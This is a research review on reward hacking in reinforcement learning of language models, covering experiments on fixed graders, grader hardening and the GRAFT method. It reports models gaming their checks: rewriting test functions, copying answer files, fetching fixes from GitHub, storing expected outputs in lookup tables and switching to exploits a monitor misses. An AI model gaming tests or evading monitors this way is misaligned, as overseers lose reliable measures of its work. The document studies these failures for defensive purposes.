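Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested frozen graders in a setting closer to current practice in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. A judge model checked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it judged satisfied. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models served as the reference.

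Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge credited but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated the share that all three reference models rejected.

| Judge paying the reward | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the rate rose and then levelled off. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

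The share of new credits that are wrong can rise even if the model isn't finding exploits any faster. Suppose that early in training, each check finds 60 new credits that are right and 40 that are wrong. Later, the model has made most of the honest improvements it can, and each check finds 20 right and 40 wrong. The measured rate goes from 40% to 67%, about the rise in the medical runs, although the number of new wrong credits per check hasn't changed. Wrong credits would still accumulate, so the medical result supports the growth claim, but it is weaker evidence that hacking accelerates.

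Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted content that was only related to the criterion. Training produced more of these errors, but the mix barely changed during training or between the two judges.

That is an important difference from the second curve in the table of outcomes. If the kinds of error stay constant, an audit early in training can find all of them, and a developer knows what to repair before the problem grows. But the categories are so broad that new tricks could go unnoticed within them. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the errors reflect basic limits of grading by checklist, because two very different judges made them in the same proportions.

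### Sudden onset

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave the best-known examples of abrupt change. They trained agents of different sizes on each of nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments. In four of the five cases where hacking appeared, the true reward fell suddenly as the networks grew.

In one simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged the car, slowing the traffic behind it a little. Networks above a certain size kept the car stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the other cars, which were far more numerous, moved faster, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrived. A researcher testing only the small networks would have had no reason to expect this.

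Reward hacking can also appear suddenly with more training steps, even if the model gains no new ability and the training process stays the same. Suppose a model uses an exploit in one attempt in 1,000 at first, and training doubles the odds every ten steps. The exploit reaches 10% of attempts at about step 68 and 90% at about step 131. Anyone who stopped at step 50 would have seen it in only about 3% of attempts.

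Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows the pattern in a model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers asked it for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a particular word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of responses at the start and in half of them after 11 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.6% and took 18 steps to reach half, and "copper" started at 0.31% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100. The starting rates for "copper" and "Tuesday" are rough, since they correspond to only two occurrences and one occurrence in 640 responses. Still, the rarer words took longer to spread, and even the rarest ended up in nearly half of responses.

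If a single exploit causes an onset of this kind, it is weak evidence for the structural account, because one repair would remove the exploit. The onset still makes short tests unreliable. An experimenter can partly compensate by estimating the exploit's frequency while it is still rare and checking whether its odds are growing at a steady rate.

### Steps, attempts and model size

"More RL" can mean more steps, more attempts at each task or a larger model. An experiment should vary these one at a time because they can affect reward hacking differently.

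More attempts per task mainly help the model find rare exploits. If an exploit appears once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing it and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. Deng and colleagues found that reward hacking can start earlier with larger groups. But with the same number of tasks per step, groups of 64 use four times as many attempts as groups of 16. Hacking could therefore start at an earlier step but after more total attempts, so experimenters should plot the results against both steps and total attempts.

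The evidence on the effect of model size is conflicting. In the simulations by Pan and colleagues, whether a model behaved honestly or hacked often depended on its size. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with models of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. At both sizes, as at the original one, the share of new credits that were wrong started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

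A faulty reward can appear safe when networks are made larger but still lead to lower true reward when training runs longer. For an Atari game reward that penalized jerky movement too lightly, Pan and colleagues report no drop in true reward as networks grew. When they trained an agent for longer on a reward with that fault, its true reward rose at first and then fell.

Comparisons of size should also stay within one model family. Khalifa and colleagues tested their Countdown-Code models on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, after the same fine-tuning and RL. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's hacking rate was 41%, up from 4% before this training, while the slightly larger Qwen3-8B's was 17%. The difference probably has more to do with what the models learned earlier than with their size, but an experimenter who compared only those two might conclude that size protects against hacking.

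### Plateaus and weak exploration

Wong and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of longer training. Their model earned reward if its program passed a function called `run_tests()`, which a loophole let the model write itself. The standard runs lasted 400 steps with 256 attempts per step. On an easier set of problems, hacking took over in six of ten runs. When the researchers extended all ten to 800 steps, hack rates on the test problems barely changed in any of them.

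This result is evidence against the growth claim, but only for one planted loophole and one doubling of training. Hacking already dominated six of the runs, so it had little room to increase. The other four are more informative because the models still made little use of the loophole when it stayed open for another 400 steps, possibly because RL had made their honest solutions so dominant that they rarely tried anything else. The training also included a KL penalty, which can hold hacking at a stable level. For budget reasons, the researchers did not extend the runs on harder problems.

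*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports that models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the researchers told them to look for hacks. The researchers built an environment called djinn with about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own faulty grader, and one secure grader serves as the reference. The problem descriptions contain hints from which a model could work out the exploit. The researchers mainly trained the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models, and tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings.

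In the published run, the gap between the faulty and secure graders' rewards grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward itself. Even that gap overstated deliberate hacking, because many of the programs counted as hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that a weak test suite had missed.

A follow-up suggests that the models' inclinations limited their hacking more than their abilities did. The researchers fine-tuned several models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, and Qwen less than 5%. A flat curve from Qwen 3 in this environment is therefore weak evidence of what GPT-OSS would do with the same graders and compute.

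Qwen 3 models resisted hacking in djinn, yet a smaller Qwen 3 model hacked in every standard run by Wong and colleagues. One possible explanation is that the `run_tests()` exploit worked on every problem in the latter runs, whereas djinn divided its problems among 26 exploits. This fits Li and colleagues' finding, in a small multiplication model, that training amplifies a wrong answer more when many tasks accept it. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, but an experimenter could do so by keeping djinn's problems and varying only the number of exploit types.

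An experimenter can check whether a plateau reflects weak exploration by increasing the number of attempts per task, starting the model with a few examples of the exploit, or instructing it to search for exploits and then continuing training without the instruction. If hacking then takes over and persists, the model plateaued earlier because it had failed to find the exploit. If hacking fades, the plateau is better evidence that this grader and these tasks favour honest work.

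It is also hard to recognize a plateau from a short run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, modelled true performance with an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is performance before training, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain is reached, and B sets the curve's steepness. The curve, fitted to the first half of a very long run, accurately predicted the second half. Researchers could fit the same curve to the hack share and test its predictions in the same way. But the formula has a ceiling built in, so a good fit is not evidence that the ceiling exists. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted its own training runs with both a curve that levels off and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, and both described the observed range well.

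The choice of curve can greatly change the forecast, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the hack share is 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% after 100, 200, 400 and 800 steps. With steps on a log scale, a straight line fits these points exactly. An S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 40% fits them to within 0.6 percentage points, far less than the variation between seeds. At 80,000 steps, the line predicts 58% and the curve predicts 39%.

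### Declines and task difficulty

The share of passing attempts that are hacks can fall even if the model hacks just as often. If 10% of attempts use an exploit throughout and honest success rises from 10% to 60%, that share drops from 50% to 14%. The model has become better at these tasks, but it may hack just as much on the next tasks it finds difficult.

Difficulty also affects whether hacking takes hold. Wong and colleagues prepared three sets of problems, of which the starting model solved 20%, 38% and 49%. Hacking took hold in every unmonitored run on the hardest set and in 60% of unmonitored runs on the easiest. It also took hold about 70 steps later on the easiest set, on average. The 60% figure comes from only ten runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

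The arithmetic of GRPO suggests that training reinforces a newly discovered exploit about twice as strongly on hard tasks as on easier ones. When hacks are still rare, a successful hack scores about 0.8 above the group average on a task with a 20% honest success rate, but only 0.5 above on a task with a 50% rate. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores, as Wong and colleagues did, gives advantages of about 2 and 1.

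Prime Intellect found that a model can also learn to hack sooner when its task is very easy. Its model had to satisfy a list of writing rules and earned a secret bonus for using the word "silver". With seven rules and partial credit, which let the model improve gradually, the word appeared in half of responses after 77 steps. This took 47 steps when the model had only one rule, which it always followed, and 38 steps when it had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never managed. The result for the easy task depends on the bonus being added to the ordinary reward, because a model that already passes every time under a pass-or-fail grader gains nothing by hacking.

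Freezing the tasks, as the design requires, makes this confound unavoidable, because the same tasks get easier as the model learns. The experimenter can deal with it in two ways:

- Include tasks with a wide range of difficulty, group them by the starting model's success rate, and report a separate curve for each group.
- From each saved copy, start a short branch of training on new tasks that this copy truly solves about 20% of the time, with a grader that has the same faults.

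If hacking declines on the original tasks but returns in every branch, it declined because the tasks were easy, and the structural account remains viable. If hacking doesn't return in any branch, the fixable account has much stronger support. Comparisons between model sizes also need to account for task difficulty. Running every size on the same tasks shows the overall effect of a larger model, and choosing tasks so that every size has the same solve rate shows how much of that effect remains when difficulty is equal.

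### How far these tests are from frontier training

The partial tests are tiny by the standards of the leading labs. Prime Intellect reports that one of its experiments cost $0.64. Moya and colleagues sampled only 320 responses in each run where hacking almost replaced correct answers. Deng and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter runs averaged about 49 GPU-hours and used a `run_tests()` loophole like the one in Wong and colleagues' experiment.

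Khatri and colleagues report that the RL that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours. That is about 2,000 times as much, or eleven doublings, without allowing for its faster chips. The extension from 400 to 800 steps covered one doubling. Khatri and colleagues also report that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and the gap to today's largest runs is probably wider.

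Part of this gap comes from model size and longer responses, so it is smaller when measured in steps. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues lasted 7,400 steps, about nine times as long as the extended runs. It used an 8-billion-parameter model and also took 100,000 GPU-hours. They trained on maths problems with checkable answers and did not measure hacking, but their run shows that a fixed-grader experiment of this length is technically feasible. At 100,000 GPU-hours per run, ten seeds in each of two arms would take 2 million GPU-hours, so researchers outside the largest labs will probably have to run many seeds at short lengths and only a few at the longest.

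## Hardening the grader at fixed compute

Training against an unchanged grader can test the growth claim, but not whether repairs work. To test repairs, researchers have to hold compute fixed and change the grader.

### Two arms and a separate check

The basic experiment trains two copies of one starting model on the same tasks, with the same seeds, settings and number of steps. One copy gets its reward from the original grader and the other from a hardened version. A reference grader not used in training then scores both copies.

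Neither arm's own reward can measure success. Suppose somebody seals the test file in the leap-year task and adds a test for 1900. The hack rate on the eight attempts in the original example drops from 50% to zero, although no program has changed. The experiment has to find out whether a model trained on the hardened grader writes fewer wrong programs that the original grader would accept. An experimenter can check this by running both graders on the attempts from both arms. If the hardened arm produces as many of these programs as the other arm, the repair has corrected the scores without changing how the model behaves.

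The experimenter should also describe which errors the repair removed, since Li and colleagues found that two patches of equal size had very different effects. The hardened grader must still accept correct solutions.

| Result in the hardened arm | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Hacking falls and stays down, and ability holds up | Supports the fixable account at this amount of compute |
| Hacking falls, then returns through other faults | Supports the structural account if further repairs keep ending the same way; a single return may only mean that the first repair was too narrow |
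| Hacking does not fall | The repair missed the faults that mattered, the run was too short to change the model, or the model brought the errors with it and training barely affects them |
| Hacking falls, and so does ability | Counts against the fixable account, unless a grader that rejects less correct work restores the ability |

Only a run that continues well past the repair can distinguish the first two results. The reference grader also has to recognize exploits that nobody had listed before the repair, because those are likely to replace the old ones.

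### Weak and strong tests for short programs

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Shreshth Rajan had a language model write deliberately wrong patches and ran them against the tests that normally decide the reward. At least one wrong patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, and on 4 of 16 from R2E-Gym, a training collection. The R2E-Gym figure is probably too low, because Rajan tried only one patch per task there.

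Rajan also compared 134 published sets of results on the SWE-bench tasks. Models scored about 14 percentage points higher on the vulnerable tasks than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. But all 134 comparisons use the same 49 tasks, so any accidental difference between the two groups of tasks would affect every comparison.

An audit like this doesn't show what happens to a model that trains on the vulnerable tasks. Zhang quoted Rajan's call for "training on fixed-versus-untouched broken tasks at fixed compute" and ran a version of that experiment. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. A companion set, MBPP+, has about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. One arm earned reward for passing the original tests and the other for passing the MBPP+ tests.

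In the main experiment, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems for 400 steps, with five seeds per arm, then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Zhang registered the main analyses before collecting the data.

The Qwen arm with the weak tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. Nearly all of this came from the grading itself:

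| Share of training attempts | Original tests pay | MBPP+ tests pay |
|---|---|---|
| Earned reward | 58.8% | 50.4% |
| Earned reward and passed the MBPP+ tests | 50.0% | 50.4% |

The stricter grader paid for fewer programs, but the two models wrote programs of about the same quality.

They also did about equally well on 292 problems that Zhang had kept out of training. The hardened arm finished 0.20 points ahead, with an upper 95% bound of 0.75 points. Zhang had decided in advance that a gap below 1.5 points would count as harmless. That margin is generous, because training had raised scores on these problems by only about two points on average. A loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of that gain.

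The held-out problems were not a fully independent check either, since Zhang graded them with the same kind of tests used to reward the hardened arm. This probably favoured the hardened arm, so its true advantage may be even smaller.

### Why the errors look inherited

If the model had been learning to exploit the weak tests, the share of its rewarded programs that failed the MBPP+ tests should have risen. That share averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change well within the noise. It was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek-Coder.

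An audit that took little compute predicted which problems would produce false positives. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the starting model and calculated what fraction of the programs that passed the original tests failed the MBPP+ tests. Ranking the problems by this fraction gave a similar order to ranking them by their false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would be perfect agreement). On the problems the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

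Training had opportunities to reinforce these errors. In about 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing attempt, every passing attempt was a false positive, so all the positive reinforcement went to programs that failed the stronger tests. Yet the model did not converge on a single exploit. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 of the wrong programs that Zhang confirmed were different. The untrained models already produced most of the recurring wrong outputs. This pattern is close to what filtering alone would produce.

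Many of the programs counted as false positives were not actually wrong. Zhang checked all 2,821 from the main experiment against written rules and confirmed an error in 47.57% of them, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The others resulted from a faulty MBPP+ test, an input the problem did not allow, a difference of convention or a time limit. About 7% of rewarded attempts were therefore confirmed errors. The hardened grader must also have denied reward to some acceptable programs, which could have offset part of the benefit of rejecting bad ones.

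Zhang started new 800-step runs of DeepSeek-Coder and Llama, with three seeds per arm, to find out whether 400 steps was too short. None of the 12 runs showed a significant rise in the share of groups whose only passing attempts were false positives. For DeepSeek-Coder, the test could probably have detected a rise of about 3.4 percentage points over the run, but for Llama it would have missed a rise of about four points 63% of the time.

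One exploratory result hints that the weak tests did damage. Qwen's hardened arm finished 1.6 points ahead on held-out problems whose own tests were weak, but DeepSeek-Coder's hardened arm finished 1.4 points behind.

The experiment counts against the growth claim for small models on short problems. It is weaker evidence against the cost claim than it might seem, because there was so little learned hacking for the hardened grader to prevent. The most useful finding for the fixable account is that the faults were concentrated in a few problems. Zhang calculates that repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of the false positives, although some of those repairs would have to be made to the MBPP+ tests.

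The experiment's small scale limits what it can show. The models could write at most 640 tokens per answer and had no repository to search for a leaked solution. They may also have been too weak to find exploits that a larger model would. The 800-step runs used the same 250 problems, so they tested longer training but not harder tasks.

Errors may also be harder to recognize when the model making them is stronger. Zhang had the much larger model DeepSeek-V4-Pro score a mix of genuine passes and false positives. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model had written the programs, a randomly chosen genuine pass scored higher than a randomly chosen false positive about 89% of the time. For programs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written, the figure was only 62%. A second large model did about as badly on DeepSeek's programs, so the cause may be that those programs are harder to judge, not that DeepSeek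 was judging its own work. Developers who rely on a judge model to harden their graders could get much less help from it as the model in training approaches the judge's ability.

### Hardening tests for real repositories

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, by a separate team (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar comparison with a larger model and more realistic tasks. The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on 512 bug-fixing tasks from the SWE-Gym collection for 80 steps, with three seeds per arm. The two arms differed only in whether some tasks had extra tests.

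To write those tests, the researchers had two language models look for wrong patches among those that passed. They counted a patch as a false positive only if both models flagged it as wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. By this rule, 26% of the distinct passing patches were false positives, and another 37% were unclear. The researchers turned the scripts into 493 new tests covering 143 of the tasks.

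Training reward on those 143 tasks was about 13 points lower with the new tests. To see whether the model had changed, the researchers regraded the other arm's patches with the same tests, and its reward dropped by about as much. In the two seeds that allowed this comparison, the model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the model trained without them.

This looks like the third result in the table of outcomes, in which hacking does not fall, but the evidence for it is weak. Each task appeared only two or three times during training. The new tests also caught only a quarter of the false positives in a sample of passing patches, so the model kept earning reward for most of its wrong patches. Hacking showed no sign of growing in the arm without the new tests, where the share of passing patches that those tests would have rejected stayed near 19% throughout.

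The hardened arm's scores on two other benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, did not change detectably (−0.1 and +1.1 points). Those benchmarks can't settle whether hardening helped, because their own tests also accept wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues mention another project, Arctic-SWE, that reported a gain from stronger tests. Arctic-SWE hardened many more tasks but ran each version only once.

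Correcting the opposite error, tests that reject correct fixes, had a clearer effect. More than half of the SWE-Gym tasks the team judged had such a test, often because it required an exact message or function name that wasn't in the bug report. The team removed or repaired these tasks, and models trained on the resulting set scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks.

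New tests can easily introduce the same fault. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block the known exploits on 11 tasks, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct solution. A judge model had rated 10 of the 11 tasks as repaired after reading an earlier batch of tests. Running every new test on the correct solution and discarding those that failed left only 3 tasks repaired. Having the model write replacements raised that to 9. Automated repair can therefore work, but without this check on new tests, a developer could train on tests that reject correct solutions.

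### Hardening a test for a finished model

Some of the most impressive results for hardening come from experiments with no training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 released models multi-step jobs such as analysing logs or building a small prediction model. In the ordinary version, the workspace contained grading scripts and metadata files, as in some public benchmarks. In one case, OpenAI's o3 found a file that listed the answers and copied them, using two tool calls instead of about eight.

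The hardened version restricted access to files, protected the grading code, checked each step explicitly and randomized the intermediate outputs. The share of runs that used an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success barely changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the grading code and checking outputs more strictly were the most effective individual measures, but the measures worked better together than any did alone.

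This is good evidence that simple precautions can remove many existing opportunities to hack without making honest work harder. It is much weaker evidence about training, because a finished model can look for another exploit only within a single attempt, and whatever it finds doesn't change its weights. During training, an exploit found once by luck can change the weights and recur in later attempts. The precautions may also leave the model as inclined to hack as before, so that it resumes in a less secure workspace.

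Thaman detected exploits by applying fixed rules to the logs, and those rules are most likely to miss new exploits that replace blocked ones. A manual check of 50 runs that the rules had not flagged found no missed exploits. With a sample that small, nearly 6% of unflagged runs could still contain exploits, which is almost as high as the exploit rate in the unhardened version.

When Thaman chained steps into longer jobs, exploit rates were low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, rose sharply at five, and then levelled off. The fifth step was the first whose result the model couldn't check itself, because the grader used hidden data. The jump may therefore be due more to the hidden checks than to the length of the job.

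Exploit rates also rose when Thaman made the honest work harder but left the same exploits available. All 13 models hacked more on the harder versions, where the typical successful honest run took 23 tool calls instead of 12. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's exploit rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%, an increase that could be chance when taken alone.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, using exploits they planted in text games. A model playing Wordle or solving a Tower of Hanoi puzzle could open a hidden file with the solution or exploit a bug in the game's source code, and the software recorded each time it did. Allowing fewer guesses or adding disks made the games harder but the exploits no harder to use, and it raised the hack rate for most models.

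Both experiments suggest that hacking depends on how difficult the exploit is compared with the honest solution. Hardening makes exploits more difficult, but moving to harder tasks can cancel the benefit. An experiment on hardening should therefore vary exploit difficulty and task difficulty separately, for example by hiding the solution file behind more steps while keeping the puzzle the same. Otherwise, a repair that works on easy tasks could seem to fail later only because the tasks became harder.

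The effect of a repair also depends on which exploit it removes. In a broader test by Roth and colleagues, GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution file but exploited the planted bugs in 28% of its runs, so removing the file would not have reduced its reward hacking. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the file in 56% of runs and exploited the bugs in 32%. The two exploits appeared in different sets of games, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

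### Repairing environments during one large run

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), from the company General Reasoning, gives the fullest record of hardening during training. Researchers there trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of agents in 147 environments. Every one to three days, they searched between 10,000 and 100,000 training sessions for signs of hacking and other faults. By the end, they had made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories.

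Many of those fixes dealt with crashes, broken tasks or grading mistakes. The faults that allowed hacking break down as follows, with some environments counted more than once.

| Fault | Environments repaired |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages reveal answers, rubrics or the names of hidden tests | 60 |
| A constant or trivial answer earns much of the score | 16 |
| The model can hand over work that it should do itself to an existing program | 15 |
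| Files, version history or the network contain the solution | 14 |
| The reward favours something else, such as making more tool calls | 11 |
| The model can store the expected outputs in a lookup table | 2 |

Some exploits returned by another route. After the team removed the correct fixes from the version history of one group of coding tasks, 24 of 66 sessions in a later audit downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. The team then built network rules that could block downloads of a task's own code while still allowing the software packages it needed.

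A task to build a C compiler shows how a narrow repair can fail. The environment already changed the names and spacing in its test programs to catch models that had memorized outputs. One agent got around this by ignoring names and spacing when it looked up each program in a table of stored outputs. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. Changing the programs' structure as well made the table fail 98.6% of the time. Zarov and colleagues consider this change a partial solution and recommend generating new programs for every test.

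These cases fit the second result in the table of outcomes, but they don't show that repairs always fail. The team came to prefer fixes that removed a whole class of exploits, such as generating new test programs, over fixes that blocked one route at a time. Some of the new checks also blocked honest work and had to be corrected.

The record is suggestive but incomplete evidence about the effort and trade-offs involved in repair. All the fixes went into the same run, so there is no comparison run without them to show how much hacking they prevented or whether the model lost any ability. The number of fixes also doesn't measure the hours or money spent on them. Still, one repair can protect a great many tasks, because the 147 environments together contained about 2.2 million.

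Faults in the tests for individual tasks probably take more work to repair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised coding benchmark, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks it started with. An automated audit sent 387 tasks to engineers for revision, and a later round of checks still flagged 200. These counts don't show whether repairs will take more work as models improve, but Anthropic reports that reducing reward hacking in RL becomes harder as models advance.

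To turn a record like Avalon-M1's into a test of the cost claim, a developer could set aside a few environments, save a copy of the model before each round of repairs, and train that copy for a while with the faults left in place. If the developer also recorded the hours spent on each repair, they could work out how much hacking each hour prevented.

### A third arm that changes how the model learns

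Hardening is based on the assumption that a model will learn whatever the grader rewards. A third arm can test this by keeping the faulty grader and changing what the model retains from attempts that look like hacks.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, introduce a method of this kind called GRAFT. It relies on a monitor that recognizes some hacks but not others, and works in four steps:

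1. Add two small sets of new parameters to the model, one to keep and one to discard, and freeze the rest.
2. When the monitor doesn't flag an attempt, let the update change both sets.
3. When it does flag one, let the update change only the set to be discarded, at double strength.
4. After training, delete that set.

A flagged attempt still earns its full reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding a hack from the monitor. The method also includes some training with the discardable set switched off, usually in a separate environment without exploits, so that the model learns to work without that set.

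The researchers tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, the arithmetic environment where a model can rewrite its own test. Before RL, they fine-tuned the model on examples that included some hacks, and it then hacked in 4.7% of attempts. Their monitor caught every case in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes, but missed every other kind of hack.

| Training method | Hacking afterwards |
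|---|---|
| Faulty reward, no intervention | Most attempts replaced the test |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | No replaced tests, but about 26% of attempts removed a rule from the test |
| GRAFT's two sets of parameters, but without using the monitor | About 22% of attempts |
| GRAFT, before deleting the second set | Up to 38% of attempts replaced the test |
| GRAFT, after deleting it | Almost none of any kind |

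The penalty is a form of hardening because it stops a known exploit from earning reward. The result is an unusually clear example of hacking that returns through another fault. The unflagged exploit appeared in only 1.6% of attempts before RL, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Anyone relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer hacked.

GRAFT avoided this without an obvious loss of ability. On a version of the task with no opportunity to hack, the final model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model, in line with the best alternatives. The comparison with the version that ignored the monitor shows that adding parameters and deleting half of them was not enough by itself.

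Exploits the monitor misses hardly appeared during the GRAFT runs, so the result doesn't show that deletion removes them. The complete model was already earning reward by replacing the test, so a second exploit would have added little. Six toy environments provide better evidence. In one, a 135-million-parameter model answered simple questions and earned a bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed", but the monitor overlooked "indeed". With a penalty, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently. Across the six environments, models trained with GRAFT often learned both the flagged and the unflagged exploits, and deletion reduced both.

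GRAFT may also run into trouble outside these experiments. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments and monitors for which penalties fail, so their results don't show how often GRAFT would be the better choice. GRAFT sometimes did worse than penalties on the intended task. If the complete model comes to hack on every attempt, it produces no honest work to learn from. In the toy environments, skipping the training that is done with the second set switched off ruined performance on the intended task in two of the six cases.

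The method also depends on labels. A LessWrong post, *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, tried to separate hacks from honest work without labelling any attempts, and suppressed only about 63% of hacking.

If GRAFT worked at large scale with realistic monitors, the structural account would still be right that outcome-based training rewards hacking and that the complete model learns it, as the 38% figure illustrates. But the released model would not necessarily hack, even if nobody could afford a sound grader. The cost claim would therefore matter less, because developers would have an alternative to hardening the grader.

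Part of the work would then move from the grader to the monitor, which has to catch enough hacks for the second set of parameters to absorb the behavior. An exploit that has little in common with the flagged ones could still change both sets and survive the deletion. Researchers could test this by planting two unrelated exploits, letting the monitor flag only one, and making sure that the model uses both during training. If the unflagged exploit disappears along with the flagged one, a monitor that catches only some exploits may be enough. If it remains, developers who use GRAFT would have to keep finding new exploits, much as they do when they harden a grader.

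## Varying compute and hardening together

The question is how much more hardening developers need each time they increase RL compute. Researchers can train for longer against an unchanged grader to measure how fast hacking grows, and repair the grader at fixed compute to measure how much the repair helps. Neither experiment includes the runs that matter most, in which a model trains for a very long time against a well-hardened grader. Researchers could predict those runs by combining the two results, but only by assuming that hacking grows at the same rate however good the grader is.

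The rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that assumption, because wrong credits became more common only under the weak judge. On medical answers from the untrained model, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and the strong judge 4.8%. During training, the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits. If that pattern is typical, a better grader helps more during training than one would expect from its error rate beforehand. But the comparison involved only two judges, with one run for each judge and subject.

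Gao and colleagues varied both factors over many levels. In their RL formula, α stayed about the same for every size of reward model, while β fell as the reward model grew. The true score peaks at a distance of exp(α/β − 1) from the starting model, so if α is 1, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 makes that distance 2.7 times as large. A modest improvement in the grader can therefore make a much longer run safe, at least when the grader is a learned reward model.

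### The grid

A direct test of the cost claim would cross four levels of compute with four levels of hardening and run each combination with five seeds, for 80 runs. The compute levels might be 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 training steps, and the hardening levels 10, 40, 160 and 640 hours of work. The starting model, tasks and training settings would stay the same, and one reference grader would score every run.

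Hardening effort needs a unit that anyone can count, such as reviewer hours or money spent searching for exploits. The number of repairs is a poor unit, because the 305 fixes that Zarov and colleagues made during the Avalon-M1 run addressed problems ranging from crashes to leaked answers. Repairs can also differ in how much they help. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) added checks one at a time to a deliberately faulty arithmetic grader that at first accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut the number accepted to 28. Rejecting answers that contradicted themselves removed none of those 28, and stricter matching of numbers then removed them all.

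The people hardening the graders shouldn't see the training results. If they did, they could fix exploits that the longest runs had found, and the measured effect of their hours would include knowledge that came from training compute. The final score should also cover exploits they didn't know about. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) did this by collecting publicly reported exploits, keeping them out of the hardening process, and then having a strong model try each one on the hardened graders.

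If one team did all the hardening, a single lucky discovery could affect all 20 runs at a given hardening level. Five teams working independently would be better, with each saving a copy of its grader after 10, 40, 160 and 640 hours. Training one model on each copy at each compute level gives the same 80 runs, with one seed per team.

Blind hardening probably underestimates what developers can achieve, since in practice they watch training and fix the problems they find. Another arm could let the team do this while recording its hours.

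### How much effort more compute requires

Suppose the results fit the formula

hack rate = k · C^b · E^(−c),

where C is compute, E is hardening effort and k is a constant. The exponent b measures how fast hacking grows with compute, and c measures how fast hardening reduces it. Keeping the hack rate constant while compute rises by a factor m requires multiplying effort by m^(b/c). The same calculation works for the hack share, which is the better measure for a verdict because filtering alone can raise the hack rate.

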